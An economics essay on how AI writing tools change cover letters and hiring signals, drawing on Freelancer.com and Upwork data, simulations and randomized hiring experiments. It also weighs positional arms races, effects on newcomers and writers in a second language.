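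Economists call a good positional when its value depends on how it compares with what others have. Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, gives the example of job candidates who start wearing expensive tailored suits. Other candidates then make a worse impression and may have to spend as much to keep up. Once everyone has done so, each has the same chance as before, and they might all welcome a limit on spending. AI can give an applicant this kind of edge in quality, but the edge disappears when rivals get the same tool.

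Frank also quotes Adam Smith on linen shirts, which illustrate the motive to avoid falling below the norm rather than to stand out. Smith wrote that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that in his day a respectable laborer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. People would take its absence as a sign of poverty so severe that only very bad conduct could explain it. In the worked example, people still have this motive to use AI after everyone has adopted it and it no longer gives anyone an edge.

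A third motive is the volume of applications. Suppose an employer reads 12 of 30 applications, chosen at random, so each has a 40% chance of being read. If AI doubles the number of applications to 60 and the employer still reads 12, the chance falls to 20%, however good the letter is. Ruth then has to apply for twice as many jobs to get as many letters read as before, and if all her rivals do the same, nobody gets ahead. She may need a chatbot to write that many letters, even if she would write better ones without it.

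This fits the definition of a positional arms race in *Social norms as positional arms control agreements* (2012), where rivals make escalating investments that cancel each other out. Critics usually object that such races waste resources. Frank (2005) argues in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* that they draw resources away from goods whose value depends less on comparison, such as leisure. If people cared equally about their relative position in both kinds of goods, there would be no race, because getting ahead in one would mean falling equally far behind in the other.

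Unlike the suits, AI ghostwriting reduces the time it takes to compete. If Ruth polishes one letter with a chatbot and then stops for the night, she may have more leisure than when she wrote her own. The waste that Frank describes returns if she spends the saved hour on ten more applications.

Kashdan and Klein dispute several of Frank's assumptions, including that leisure is much less positional than the things he wants to tax and that voluntary arrangements fail to correct the harm. Their second objection is partly persuasive in hiring. Applicants may be unable to agree to limit their use of AI, but an employer who learns nothing from cover letters has their own reason to stop asking for them.

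Akerlof (1976), in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, applied the term "rat race" to working conditions. Employers can't observe everything about a worker, so they rely on a few easily observed characteristics, which Akerlof called indicators. Workers then have a reason to overdo whatever serves as an indicator.

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, found this pattern in large American law firms. Partners share income, so they want to promote associates inclined to work very hard, and they judge this partly by the hours associates bill to clients. As a result, associates work inefficiently long hours.

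Those hours are both a burden and informative because they are hard to work. Somebody who hates long hours will struggle to bill as many as a colleague who doesn't mind them. An AI-polished letter that takes everyone 2 points of effort is neither a great burden nor informative. The law firms' hours are more like the 51-point letter that able applicants had to write to stand out. Complaints about an AI rat race in hiring are therefore more convincing when applicants have to write more, or apply to more places, than when they only have to click a button.

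### When the pressure fades

The pressure to polish falls if readers pay less attention to the text. In Cowgill and colleagues' model, writers' effort is proportional to the weight readers give the pitch. Using the variances from their illustration, and assuming that expertise is unrelated to how much AI improves a pitch, that weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when AI becomes available, so writers put in half as much effort. In an appendix, they treat effort as how intensively writers use AI, which responds to readers' attention in a similar way.

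But when AI is cheap, using it remains worthwhile until readers ignore the text almost completely. In the worked example, a plain letter earns 25 less than a polished one. Halving that difference would leave 12.50, still more than six times the cost of polishing. The employer would have to cut the difference by 92% to bring it down to that cost, which is 2. So even after the link between tailoring and callbacks on Freelancer.com halved, workers may still have had plenty of reason to use the site's AI tool. And if employers ignored the text altogether, applicants would still have a reason to use AI to send more applications, perhaps a stronger one because a careless letter would no longer hurt them.

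Readers may instead start to penalize polish. In another appendix, Cowgill and colleagues consider a reader who can't see how much AI each writer used. With the same variances, she attributes half of any unexpected improvement in a pitch to AI use, a quarter to expertise and a quarter to chance. If she cares only about expertise, a better pitch still raises her opinion of the writer a little. But if she dislikes AI use more than half as much as she values expertise, a better pitch lowers it. Cowgill and colleagues leave the causes of hidden AI use to future experiments.

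Penalizing polished letters removes the pressure to sound polished, but not necessarily the pressure to use AI, because an applicant can ask a chatbot for short sentences and a few flaws. If employers began to pay more to applicants whose letters looked written without AI, weaker applicants would produce such letters too, and the letters would be worth 75 on average, like the polished ones.

Abstaining is safest when the reader values a personal voice and can recognize it. An editor hiring a columnist wants to know how the applicant writes, and can compare the application with earlier columns. The shop owner hiring Ruth mostly wants the checkout page to work. He may enjoy how her application is written, but he can't tell whether she wrote it because he has never read anything else by her.

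### When the two people have to meet

In dating, it is easier to tell whether someone wrote their own messages, because the two people eventually meet. Suppose 10 of every 100 opening messages Dan writes himself lead to a date, and half of those dates go well. With 100 messages from a chatbot he would get 20 dates, but the women would arrive expecting someone different from him, and only a fifth of the dates would go well. He would have four good dates with AI and five without it, so he should write his own messages.

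Then other men start using chatbots, and Dan's own messages look flat beside theirs. His messages now lead to only five dates, of which an average of 2.5 go well. AI-written messages still lead to 15, of which three go well. He now does slightly better with AI, though he was better off when nobody used it and he had five good dates. This is compelled adoption, and it also leaves him with 12 disappointing evenings. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on rivals' AI use reducing the good dates he gets from his own messages more than those he gets from AI-written ones.

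It also depends on what Dan wants. A man who only wants dates would use a chatbot from the start, even without pressure from rivals, because he would get 20 dates instead of 10. Someone like Marie Lansley might do the same, because her unaided openers would undersell her. If a chatbot corrects that, she would get more dates, and they should go as well as before.

In Vaccari's model, able applicants use a work trial, the nearest equivalent to a first date, before they put extra work into letters. Dan has to write first, because he can't show a woman what he is like in person until his messages have persuaded her to meet him. The pressure to use AI is therefore probably strongest for the opening line. It may be safer to stop after that, since each further message from the chatbot adds to the impression he will have to live up to. She can reduce the pressure by suggesting a phone call after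 the first few messages.

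## Freelance marketplace records before and after AI writing tools

Freelancer.com records when each worker opens an advertisement, when they apply, and whether they click on the site's own writing tool. These records give some evidence of how long a cover letter took and whether AI wrote it, which an employer can't see from the letter itself. Two teams of economists (Galdin and Silbert; Cui and colleagues) used them to compare applications before and after AI writing tools arrived.

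Employers posted 1.1 million jobs on the site in the 2024 financial year, and the average completed job paid $334. Bidding on a job is free, but a worker's membership plan limits how many bids they can make each month. Free members could make 6, members of the $4.99 Basic plan 50, and members of the $8.95 Plus plan 100.

On April 19, 2023, without notice, the site gave everyone on the Plus plan or above a tool called the AI Bid Writer at no extra charge. It drafts a letter, which the worker can edit or send as is. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks earlier, so workers without the tool could also get help from AI, and the site's records don't show when they did.

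Cui and colleagues reproduce a letter written with the tool. An employer wanted part of a WordPress site to move sideways as visitors scrolled down, and the letter began by restating the request almost word for word. It also said the worker had checked the linked example. The tool used only the advertisement and the worker's profile, so this claim was a guess unless the worker added it.

### What a tailored proposal was worth

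Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on each of the nine criteria. They counted the five tailoring criteria double and scaled the total to run from 0 to 18. If a proposal was almost identical to another from the same worker, they set its tailoring scores to zero. They also had people score a small sample, and the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other. Before ChatGPT, the average score was 5.2.

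Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between opening the advertisement and applying, which was available for about 70% of applications. Many of the others had no recorded click, probably because the worker used software that collected advertisements automatically. The measure can't distinguish time spent working on an application from time spent doing something else, although Galdin and Silbert excluded times over twelve minutes.

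The researchers estimated the dollar value of tailoring by looking at which applicants employers hired among those they had probably considered. Before ChatGPT, a tailoring score one standard deviation higher, or about three points, improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $25.67 less, a large discount for jobs with an average winning bid of $113. Between late March and July 2024, one standard deviation was worth $14.85. Scores also varied more by then, so a standard deviation covered more points, and the value of a single point had fallen by almost two thirds, from about $9 to about $3.

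Before ChatGPT, a score three points higher was associated with a 30% to 40% higher chance of being hired. The advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and fell to about 10% after the site introduced its own tool. The timing makes AI the most likely cause, though other things changed on the site over this period.

Proposals written with the site's tool averaged 11.9 points in 2024, but scores across all proposals varied more than before. Employers could still tell a well-tailored proposal from a poor one. However, among the workers who got the job, a higher score no longer predicted a five-star finish. The time they had spent applying still predicted one, almost as strongly as before, but among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer tended to score lower. Conscientious workers were therefore still worth finding, but employers could no longer identify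 them by looking for a tailored proposal.

### How the simulation works

These comparisons don't show whether employers ended up with weaker workers. AI may also have changed which jobs employers posted and how well workers could do them. Galdin and Silbert used their model of the pre-ChatGPT market to isolate the effect of losing the signal.

Each worker in the model has an ability and a cost, which is the lowest pay they would accept for the job. They choose how much to bid and how much effort to put into the proposal. As in Spence's model, effort is easier for more able workers. More effort produces a higher score on average, though luck also affects the score. The employer sees the score but not the effort, and either hires the applicant with the best combination of expected ability, price and other characteristics, such as reputation, or hires nobody.

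Galdin and Silbert couldn't observe workers' costs or abilities, so they inferred them from workers' choices, assuming that each worker chose the best bid and effort for themselves. Suppose a bid of $140 has a 2% chance of winning, and each extra dollar would lower that chance by 0.02 percentage points. On average, bidding a dollar more would gain the worker 2 cents in pay but lose them 0.02% of the profit from the job. At the best bid, the gain and loss are equal, so the profit must be $100 and the worker's cost $40.

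Galdin and Silbert inferred ability in a similar way. If one worker spends five minutes on a proposal and another with the same prospects stops after one, the first must find effort easier, so the model assigns the first a higher ability. They could then use these abilities to estimate what an employer should conclude from a given score and how much he would pay for ability itself, which was about $52 for one standard deviation.

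The correlation between proposal scores and workers' ability was 0.55, so proposals were quite informative about ability. A worker's reputation, country and how quickly they found the advertisement together explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. More able workers also tended to have slightly higher costs, perhaps because they had better alternatives.

Galdin and Silbert then removed proposals from the model and let workers choose new bids. Employers had to judge each applicant by the average ability of workers with a similar reputation, country and arrival time. They hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and the bottom fifth 14% more often. Both figures are simulated from data collected before ChatGPT, and nobody has observed such a change in actual hiring. In the simulation, able workers with high costs lost the most, 24%, because they could not show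 their ability or afford to undercut the others.

Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that the direction of this result follows from the model's design. If able workers stand out by their effort and employers can no longer see that effort, employers will hire fewer able workers. How many fewer is estimated from the data, and the estimate depends on whether time spent on a proposal reflects ability. That time is linked to finishing jobs with five-star ratings, which is some reason to think it does. But the model also implies that more than a quarter of workers would have paid to be hired. Galdin and Silbert suspect that these workers wanted to build a reputation, a motive the model leaves out.

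In 2024 employers were still willing to pay about $15 for a better proposal, so proposals had lost only part of their value as a signal. The 19% figure therefore fits the simulation, in which the signal disappears completely, better than it fits the marketplace records.

### Simulated and observed changes

Some press reports have presented simulated results as observed ones. A December 2025 CNN story by Ebanks, *AI hiring is here. It’s making companies — and job seekers — miserable*, reported that hiring and starting wages dropped after ChatGPT made it harder to identify qualified applicants, and that job seekers who use AI are less likely to be hired. Galdin and Silbert estimated the drops in hiring and wages using the simulation, which removes everyone's proposals and doesn't compare AI users with other workers. The Tuck School of Business, where Galdin teaches, correctly describes the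 changes for the top and bottom fifths as simulated.

The records do show what happened to some of the same outcomes:

| Outcome | Simulated effect of losing the signal | Observed change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average winning bid | −5% | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% | −3% |
| Hiring of the most able fifth | −19% | Not measured |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% | Not measured |

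Hiring and pay fell slightly, but the records don't show that the loss of the signal was responsible. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, which could have lowered pay even if proposals had stayed as informative as before.

The lowest bidder won 24% of awarded jobs before ChatGPT and 16% afterwards, which seems to contradict the simulation, in which workers compete harder on price. But the lowest bidder had many more rivals afterwards, so the drop doesn't settle whether price came to matter more. Galdin and Silbert estimate from actual hiring choices that employers' sensitivity to price barely changed.

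### What the tool did for its users

Cui and colleagues studied a shorter period, about eight months around the tool's launch, but many more applications (5.8 million bids). The jobs were in internet marketing and PHP, a programming language for websites. The figures here come from the main text of their paper, which differs in places from the abstract.

They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the advertisement. This takes much less computing than having a language model read every letter, but a letter can score higher just by repeating the employer's words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the WordPress letter scored 0.54, about five times the average before the tool was introduced.

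Workers used the tool for 16.8% of all letters. About 65% of those with access tried it at least once. Around a quarter used it for more than 90% of their bids, and nearly half used it for fewer than 10%. Workers sent more than three quarters of the letters drafted with the tool within a minute of clicking for a draft.

Cui and colleagues compared how letters changed among workers with access to the tool and among those without it. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, but workers with access wrote many of their letters without the tool. Using it raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. Tailoring rose most among workers who had tailored their letters least before the launch, which made it harder to tell careful applicants from careless ones.

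The tool's effect on callbacks is less clear. Access was associated with a 5.2% increase, from about 7.4 callbacks per hundred bids to 7.8. Cui and colleagues write in the abstract that access raised callback rates, but in the main text they call the result suggestive. They assume that callbacks in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the tool, but the groups were very different. Workers with access made about 19 bids in an active week, while the others made about 2. Unlike the tailoring result, the callback result doesn't hold up if the trends differed a fair amount.

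The size of the callback estimate is another reason for caution. It implies that using the tool added 3.2 callbacks per hundred bids, but the improvement in tailoring would have added only about 0.65 if employers had rewarded tailoring at the same rate as before the launch. The tool may have helped in other ways, such as by letting workers apply sooner, or the estimate may reflect some other difference between the groups.

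Letters written with the tool did better when workers spent longer editing them. When the same worker spent about three minutes more on a draft, the chance of a callback was about 10% higher relative to the average, and the chance of winning the job was 66% higher. But people probably edit more when a job suits them, so the editing itself may not have caused the better results.

### What happened to people who abstained

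After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Neither link had ever been strong. Before the launch, a letter one standard deviation more tailored was associated with about half an extra callback per hundred bids, and afterwards with about a quarter of one. The data begin after ChatGPT's release, when employers had probably already started to give tailored letters less weight, so the 52% measures a further decline in a market that already had AI.

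Cui and colleagues found that the reward for tailoring fell at every level, which suggests that employers had become more skeptical. This is evidence against another explanation they considered, that employers read letters as they always had but wanted them only to reach a certain standard, which more letters now met. The weight given to tailoring fell by about half among employers who had hired on the site before and by just over a quarter among those who had not.

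The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened for letters written without the tool, falling by 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with it. The larger fall suggests that employers recognized some of the tool's letters but couldn't reliably identify the rest, so they gave everyone less credit. If Ruth had kept writing her own proposals, she would have received less credit for the same care because other people could now use AI to tailor theirs. The fall may have been somewhat smaller than 36% for people who wrote everything themselves, because some of the letters written without the site's tool must have come from ChatGPT.

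This hurts people who abstain, but it doesn't show that they have to use the tool. Ruth would have a reason to switch only if the tool's letters did better than hers. Employers rewarded tailoring even less in the tool's letters, and the evidence that the tool brought more callbacks is weak.

Workers' plan purchases don't suggest much pressure either. If workers on the free and Basic plans had felt they were falling behind, some would probably have paid for Plus, but purchases and renewals of the plans that included the tool stayed stable around the launch. This is only weak evidence against pressure, because ChatGPT was a free substitute and the records cover just a few months. Still, the records show much more clearly that letters lost value than that workers felt forced to use AI.

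### Why newcomers may pay for it

As employers gave less weight to letters, they gave more to past work. In Cui and colleagues' data, the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks strengthened by 22%, although the link with final offers didn't change significantly. Galdin and Silbert estimate a larger shift over a longer period. Before ChatGPT, one standard deviation of reputation improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $28 less, only slightly more than a better proposal did. In 2024 it was worth $46, about three times as much as a better proposal.

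Newcomers were at a disadvantage even before ChatGPT. In Galdin and Silbert's model, employers then valued a worker with a high reputation about $87 more, on average, than one who had never won a job on the site. The average winning bid was $113, so few newcomers could offer a discount that large. A good proposal made up part of the difference, but it now makes up less, and newcomers can't earn a first review until someone hires them.

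The harm to newcomers is inferred from what employers valued, since neither team reports that newcomers' share of jobs fell. In the simulation, hiring shifted much less between reputation groups than between able and less able workers. That suggests that when employers can't judge workers by their proposals, many able newcomers lose work to weaker newcomers rather than to established workers. But the simulation holds employers' preference for reputation fixed, so it leaves out any harm from the growing weight they gave it.

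The remedies Galdin suggests in the Tuck article would affect newcomers in different ways. An employer could hire someone for the first 10% of a job before committing to the rest, which would give an unknown worker a chance to show what they can do. A site could also use AI to highlight the workers who have completed the most similar jobs. That would save employers time but make it even harder for newcomers to get started.

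Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. Bids and winning bids also stayed stable. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers made up for the less informative letters by relying on work histories. That may be right, but stable totals don't show that employers hired equally good people. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the most able workers lose a fifth of their jobs, yet total hiring falls by only 1.5%, which would be easy to miss in a chart of weekly averages.

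### When work histories matter less too

Evidence from Upwork, a rival site, complicates the idea that employers now rely less on cover letters and more on reputation. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 workers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They had no data on cover letters, so they studied how well a worker's profile predicted the number of contracts won each quarter.

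They divided each profile into four parts: the worker's self-description, education and employment, reputation on the site, and hourly rate. They made predictions with every combination of these parts to measure how much each contributed. Then they compared fields where AI can speed up much of the work, such as translation, with fields where it can do little, such as audio production.

On Upwork, the combined contribution of the first three parts fell by 7.8% in the most exposed fields relative to unexposed ones after ChatGPT's release, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. Reputation's own contribution fell by 2.9%, whereas on Freelancer.com its link with callbacks grew stronger. In the last year of the Upwork data, the combined contribution of the first three parts was down 10.1% and that of price was up 1.8%.

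These percentages may reflect lower demand for some kinds of work rather than a change in how clients read profiles. The four contributions add up to a worker's predicted demand, and contracts in the most exposed fields fell by about 7%, so some of the contributions had to fall. A profile also reveals what kind of work someone does, so if clients need fewer translators, calling oneself a translator will predict fewer contracts, even if clients read profiles as they did before.

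Siddiq and Zhang's other tests are more convincing because they compare how many contracts workers actually won. Before ChatGPT, workers with strong profiles won more contracts than those with weak ones. Afterwards, this gap narrowed by about 6% more in the most exposed fields than in unexposed ones, and by about 10% more in the last year. Demand also moved towards cheaper workers in the exposed fields, but this shift became statistically clear only in the last year.

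They interpret this as commoditization, in which clients come to see workers as interchangeable. If AI lets a mediocre translator deliver nearly the same work as an excellent one, a client has less reason to pay for an excellent record. This is a different problem from letters becoming easy to write, because the record may still show who is more able even though the client no longer needs as much ability.

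Both findings could be right. Cui and colleagues studied how employers chose among bids for jobs in two categories, mostly within a few months of the tool's launch. Siddiq and Zhang compared demand across many fields over more than three years, during which AI came to do more of the work itself. Commoditization might help newcomers, because a short record would matter less and a low price would matter more. But the Upwork sample included only workers who had won a contract in 2022, so the study can't show how people who joined later have fared.

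### From small coding jobs to ordinary hiring

Much of this evidence is old. Cui and colleagues' records are from around the 2023 launch, and Galdin and Silbert's end in July 2024. The tools have improved since then, and employers have had longer to get used to them. Scores on Freelancer.com were still rising when the data ended, and the changes on Upwork were still growing in early 2026. Tailored letters for small online jobs have therefore probably lost more value than these studies measured, though nobody has published comparable records for 2026.

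Ordinary employers may discount letters even faster than those on Freelancer.com. Most people who post jobs there hire for a single project and have little chance to learn from their mistakes, whereas a company recruiter reads applications all year. Experienced employers on Freelancer.com discounted tailoring the most.

The consequences for hiring could be better or worse than on a freelance site. Employers who interview candidates and check references can learn things they couldn't learn from a ninety-word proposal. But a school leaver applying for a first job has nothing like the ratings that employers on Freelancer.com can see next to each bid. Cui and colleagues expect the loss of information to do more harm where employers have fewer reliable alternatives.

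Freelancer.com also limits how many bids each worker can make, which may have kept the AI Bid Writer from causing a sudden rise in applications. Most company job pages have no such limit, so employers there may get many more letters just as the letters become less informative, and the two effects would be hard to separate.

AI has also changed job advertisements. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton report an experiment that offered randomly chosen employers on an online labor market an AI-written first draft of their advertisement. These employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of matches didn't rise. The extra jobs came from people less intent on hiring, and the advertisements became more generic, which wasted applicants' time. Applicants who write their own letters without AI may now be tailoring them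 to advertisements with little information about the job, from employers who may not hire anyone.

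## Hiring experiments with AI-assisted applications

Marketplace records cover real hiring, but many other things changed as AI writing tools spread. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who gets a tool or which texts a reader sees. Cowgill and colleagues did this with cover letters and business pitches to test their model of how AI affects what a reader learns. Abbas Nejad, Musillo, Wicker and Zaccaria ran two experiments, one with students and one with recruiters, for *Labor market signals*, which the Journal of Labor Economics accepted in February 2026. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) tested an older kind of writing help in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers’ resumes increases hires*. Wiles and Horton gave a chatbot to employers.

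| Experiment | Participants and date | What varied at random | Tool | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowgill and colleagues | 343 writers, spring and summer 2023 | Which pitches each reader saw, with or without AI help | ChatGPT | 801 people with experience of hiring or investing |
| *Labor market signals*, students | 137 students, spring 2024 | Which students could use AI | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Eight recruiters from four companies |
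| *Labor market signals*, recruiters | 401 recruiters | What they knew about AI use | The students' letters | The 401 recruiters |
| Wiles and colleagues | 480,948 new job seekers, June and July 2021 | Who got writing help | Grammar and style checker | Employers on an online labor market |
| Wiles and Horton | 181,962 new employers, June and July 2023 | Who could have AI draft a job advertisement | A generative AI service | Job seekers, by applying |

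### Telling experts from beginners

Cowgill and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. In the hiring half of the experiment, each writer had worked in either data science or management consulting but wrote cover letters for jobs in both. They wrote each letter without ChatGPT, then could rewrite it with ChatGPT. In the other half, entrepreneurs pitched business ideas in retail and education to investors in the same way.

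Each reader had experience in the field and judged eight pitches, knowing which ones were written with ChatGPT's help. They rated each pitch's quality and estimated the probability that its writer had worked in the field. Employers usually don't know who used AI, so this design tests whether AI hides expertise even from readers who can take its use into account.

Readers rated the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher than the others, at 2.91 out of 5 compared with 2.83. On average, they put the chance that the writer was an expert at 45% for both kinds of pitch, when the true figure was about 50%. But they were less able to tell which writers were experts when reading the ChatGPT pitches.

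Cowgill and colleagues put this loss of accuracy at 4% to 9%. The 4% is a rise in uncertainty, which is greatest when a reader puts the chance of expertise at 50%. The 9% is a rise in errors on a logarithmic scale, which magnifies the difference between an almost perfect estimate and a fairly good one. Neither figure measures how much more often readers picked the wrong person. On an ordinary scale, the average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which chance could easily explain.

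Readers mainly became more cautious. With ChatGPT, the share of their estimates that were confident and right fell from 22% to 19%, while the share that were confident and wrong fell from 17% to 16%. An employer who needs to pick out one good candidate would be hurt by having fewer confident correct judgments, but the loss is smaller than "9% more errors" suggests.

The readers were also inaccurate without ChatGPT. Their average squared error was higher than the 0.25 they would have had by putting every writer's chance of being an expert at 50%. They gave a probability above 60% to 36% of the pitches by experts and to 32% of the pitches by everyone else. Short pitches from strangers seem to have been weak evidence of expertise already, and ChatGPT made them somewhat weaker.

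The pitches became more alike, as the model predicts when AI helps weaker writers more. The variance of readers' quality ratings fell by 9%, and the variance of a standard measure of reading difficulty fell by more than half. The average pitch's reading level rose from the end of high school to the end of college. Some of the gain in quality may have come from revising, because the ChatGPT version was always the second draft.

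Readers also wanted other evidence. They said they would pay an average of $37.27 for a background check or market research when a pitch was written without ChatGPT, and 6% to 9% more when ChatGPT had helped. These were only stated amounts, but they are consistent with the behavior of employers on Freelancer.com, who gave more weight to work histories. In a follow-up survey, people judging job candidates most often preferred interviews.

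The results don't suggest much pressure to use ChatGPT when readers know who has used it. In a separate analysis of rankings, Cowgill and colleagues found that ChatGPT moved a pitch up by about two percentiles for quality but did not improve the writer's ranking for expertise, so a writer competing on expertise would have gained nothing by using it. The incentive could be stronger when readers don't know who has used it, because they can't discount the polish in one letter without discounting it in the others.

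### Better letters but no more interviews

The students in *Labor market signals* were in their final semester at Tilburg or Utrecht University and looking for work. Each had an hour to write a letter applying for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The best three letters won up to €500, and recruiters could ask to meet strong applicants. The letters averaged about 430 words, nearly five times the length of a proposal on Freelancer.com.

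Half the students watched a ten-minute guide on how to write prompts and could use ChatGPT. The others watched a guide to LinkedIn, and the researchers blocked their access to chatbots. Two recruiters from the chosen company graded each letter. They didn't know some students had used ChatGPT, because their managers had told them the exercise checked whether recruiters judged applicants consistently.

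ChatGPT raised the letters' average grade by 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few students the evidence is fairly weak. The weakest letters gained most, about 0.32 standard deviations near the bottom tenth. However, recruiters were not clearly more likely to want to interview the students who had used ChatGPT. Abbas Nejad and colleagues explain this by looking at which parts of the letters improved.

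| Part of the letter | Gain with ChatGPT, in standard deviations | Clear link with interview chances? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.25 | No |
| Closing | 0.28 | No |
| Motivation | 0.15 | Yes, the strongest |
| Layout and clarity | 0.16 | Yes |
| Experience | 0.08 | No |

Only the gains for the opening and closing were statistically clear. These are the most standardized parts of a letter, and recruiters seem to have cared more about why the student wanted the job. Students also asked GPT-3.5 to write or improve the motivation section in about 73% of the saved conversations, almost the same share as for the opening. It may have had little information to use, since only the students could supply their reasons for wanting to work at Philips.

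ChatGPT cut spelling and grammar mistakes from about twelve per letter to between seven and eight, but it also used longer words, which lowered the score on a standard test of reading ease by 12%. These changes offset each other, so the letters didn't become clearer.

This explanation is plausible, but the sample is too small to establish it. The gain for the motivation section was 0.15 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.23, so it could have been as large as the gain for the opening. The estimate for interviews is just as uncertain and doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. ChatGPT may therefore have helped these applicants, but any advantage was too small to detect with 137 of them.

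According to their browsing records, students with ChatGPT made about half as many Google searches as the others and visited 38% fewer websites. Most of them used the chatbot to research the company, so they may have learned what they needed in less time. But when applicants can use ChatGPT, a letter that mentions the company's plans is probably weaker evidence that the applicant went looking for them.

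### What recruiters do when they know

In the second experiment, 401 recruiters from Prolific each graded five letters from a set of twelve, half of which were written with ChatGPT. One group did not know that AI had been used. Another knew that some of the letters were written with ChatGPT and tried to guess which ones. The last group knew which letters were written with ChatGPT.

Recruiters' guesses about which applicants had used AI were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. They already believed that 61% of applicants used such tools, so they had a fair idea that AI use was common but couldn't tell who had used it. This matches the suspicion of all applications that seems to have developed on Freelancer.com.

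Some recruiters knew which letters had been written with ChatGPT's help, while others knew only that some letters were AI-assisted. The first group was more likely to want to interview the students who had written without ChatGPT, and the difference was greatest for the best letters. They didn't mark down the AI-assisted letters. Wiles and colleagues, however, cite a 2022 laboratory experiment by Weiss and others in which people saw job seekers as less competent and less warm when they knew that AI had helped with the writing.

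Recruiters may seem to reward unaided writing partly because they no longer suspect that AI helped write it. Recruiters who knew only that some letters were AI-assisted tended to rate the best unaided letters lower than recruiters who knew nothing about AI use. Those who knew exactly which letters were unaided rated them about the same as the recruiters who knew nothing, or slightly higher. If that pattern is real, vague warnings about AI hurt good writers who don't use it, and reliable information about who used it removes that harm.

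The evidence for this is thin, since only two of the twelve letters were both unaided and in the top third. The groups judged the same two letters, so the comparison between them is fair, but other good letters might have fared differently. The result also depends on recruiters knowing whether an applicant used AI, which they rarely do. About half of the recruiters (49%) favored requiring applicants to disclose their use of AI, but an applicant who expects a reward for writing unaided has a reason to lie.

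These recruiters would give Ruth a reason to keep writing her own letters if she could prove that she did. Without proof, they would suspect her as much as anyone else. A chatbot still might not help her, since even recruiters who knew nothing about AI preferred the top unaided letters to the top ChatGPT letters.

### Correcting mistakes and adding polish

Writing help raised hiring in the largest of these experiments. In June and July 2021, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton gave half of the people joining an online labor market a program that checked the writing in their profiles, which serve as résumés on the site. The program underlined mistakes, suggested corrections, and commented on word choice and style. It could not take instructions or write paragraphs, so most of this help was closer to correction than to AI ghostwriting.

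About 195,000 of the job seekers completed a profile and got the site's approval. Those with the program made 5% fewer errors. Employers hired 3.3% of them in their first month, compared with 3.1% of the others, a relative increase of 8%. Those hired also earned 10% more per hour than the people hired from the other group. Job seekers with the program had not, as a group, asked for more money or sent more applications, so employers had apparently chosen the ones who charged more.

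Wiles and colleagues distinguish two reasons why employers might prefer a well-written résumé. On the signaling view, good writing is evidence of ability or care, so helping everybody write well should lead employers to hire worse workers and be less satisfied with them. On the clarity view, good writing helps employers see facts that were already in the résumé, so the same help should increase hiring without making employers less satisfied.

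Employers gave workers in the two groups private ratings averaging 8.56 and 8.63 out of 10, a difference that could be due to chance. They rehired about 8% of each group. Wiles and colleagues take these results as support for the clarity view.

But these averages reveal little about the extra workers whom employers hired because of the program, who made up only about 8 in every 108 hires in the group that had it. Even if their ratings had been a full standard deviation lower, or 2.4 points, the group's average would have dropped by less than 0.2 points. Wiles and colleagues use a formula to separate out the extra workers and estimate their average rating at about 7.6, a point below the others, but with a very wide margin of error. They put the chance that the extra workers were as much as 2.4 points worse at under 10%. So employers may have been just as happy with these workers, or noticeably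 less happy.

The marketplace also funded two of the three researchers, Wiles and Horton. According to the published paper, nobody on the team received money from the maker of the writing program.

The clarity view may not apply to a chatbot, even if it is right about this program. Suppose one of Ruth's rivals writes, "I maked checkout for two shop." A grammar checker turns this into "I made checkouts for two shops", and the employer learns a fact he might have missed. A chatbot might write that the applicant has "extensive experience delivering secure payment solutions". That is more persuasive, but the employer can no longer tell how many shops it describes.

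The formal model behind the clarity view depends on this difference. It assumes that weak workers can't produce a good résumé however hard they try, because a clear account of their record would only show that they are weak. Writing help therefore makes it easier for able workers to show their ability, and weak workers can't copy them. A tool that supplies impressive content as well as correct grammar breaks that assumption. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that writing may still signal ability in writing jobs, but they had too few hired writers in their data to test this.

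ChatGPT made both kinds of change to the students' letters, removing mistakes but making the text harder to read. "AI help" can therefore raise hiring in one experiment and do little in another. The grammar checker also worked on profiles of about 70 words, written mostly by people from countries where English isn't the main language. The Dutch students had all completed degrees taught in English, so they had fewer errors to correct.

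### Writers working in a second language

It seems unfair for a good data scientist to lose a job because her English is clumsy, unless the job depends on her English. AI could remove that disadvantage. It would also help the employer, who would otherwise have missed a good candidate.

Cowgill and colleagues found some evidence that ChatGPT's effect on readers' errors depends on the writer's country. When ChatGPT helped writers from countries such as the United States and Britain, readers' errors rose by about 17% on the logarithmic scale. For writers from countries such as Poland, Mexico and South Korea, errors fell by about the same amount, probably because ChatGPT improved experts' pitches more than beginners' in this second group. Someone who has spent a career in education may know the English names of the software that schools use, even if their general English is limited. They can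 tell the chatbot what to include and notice its mistakes.

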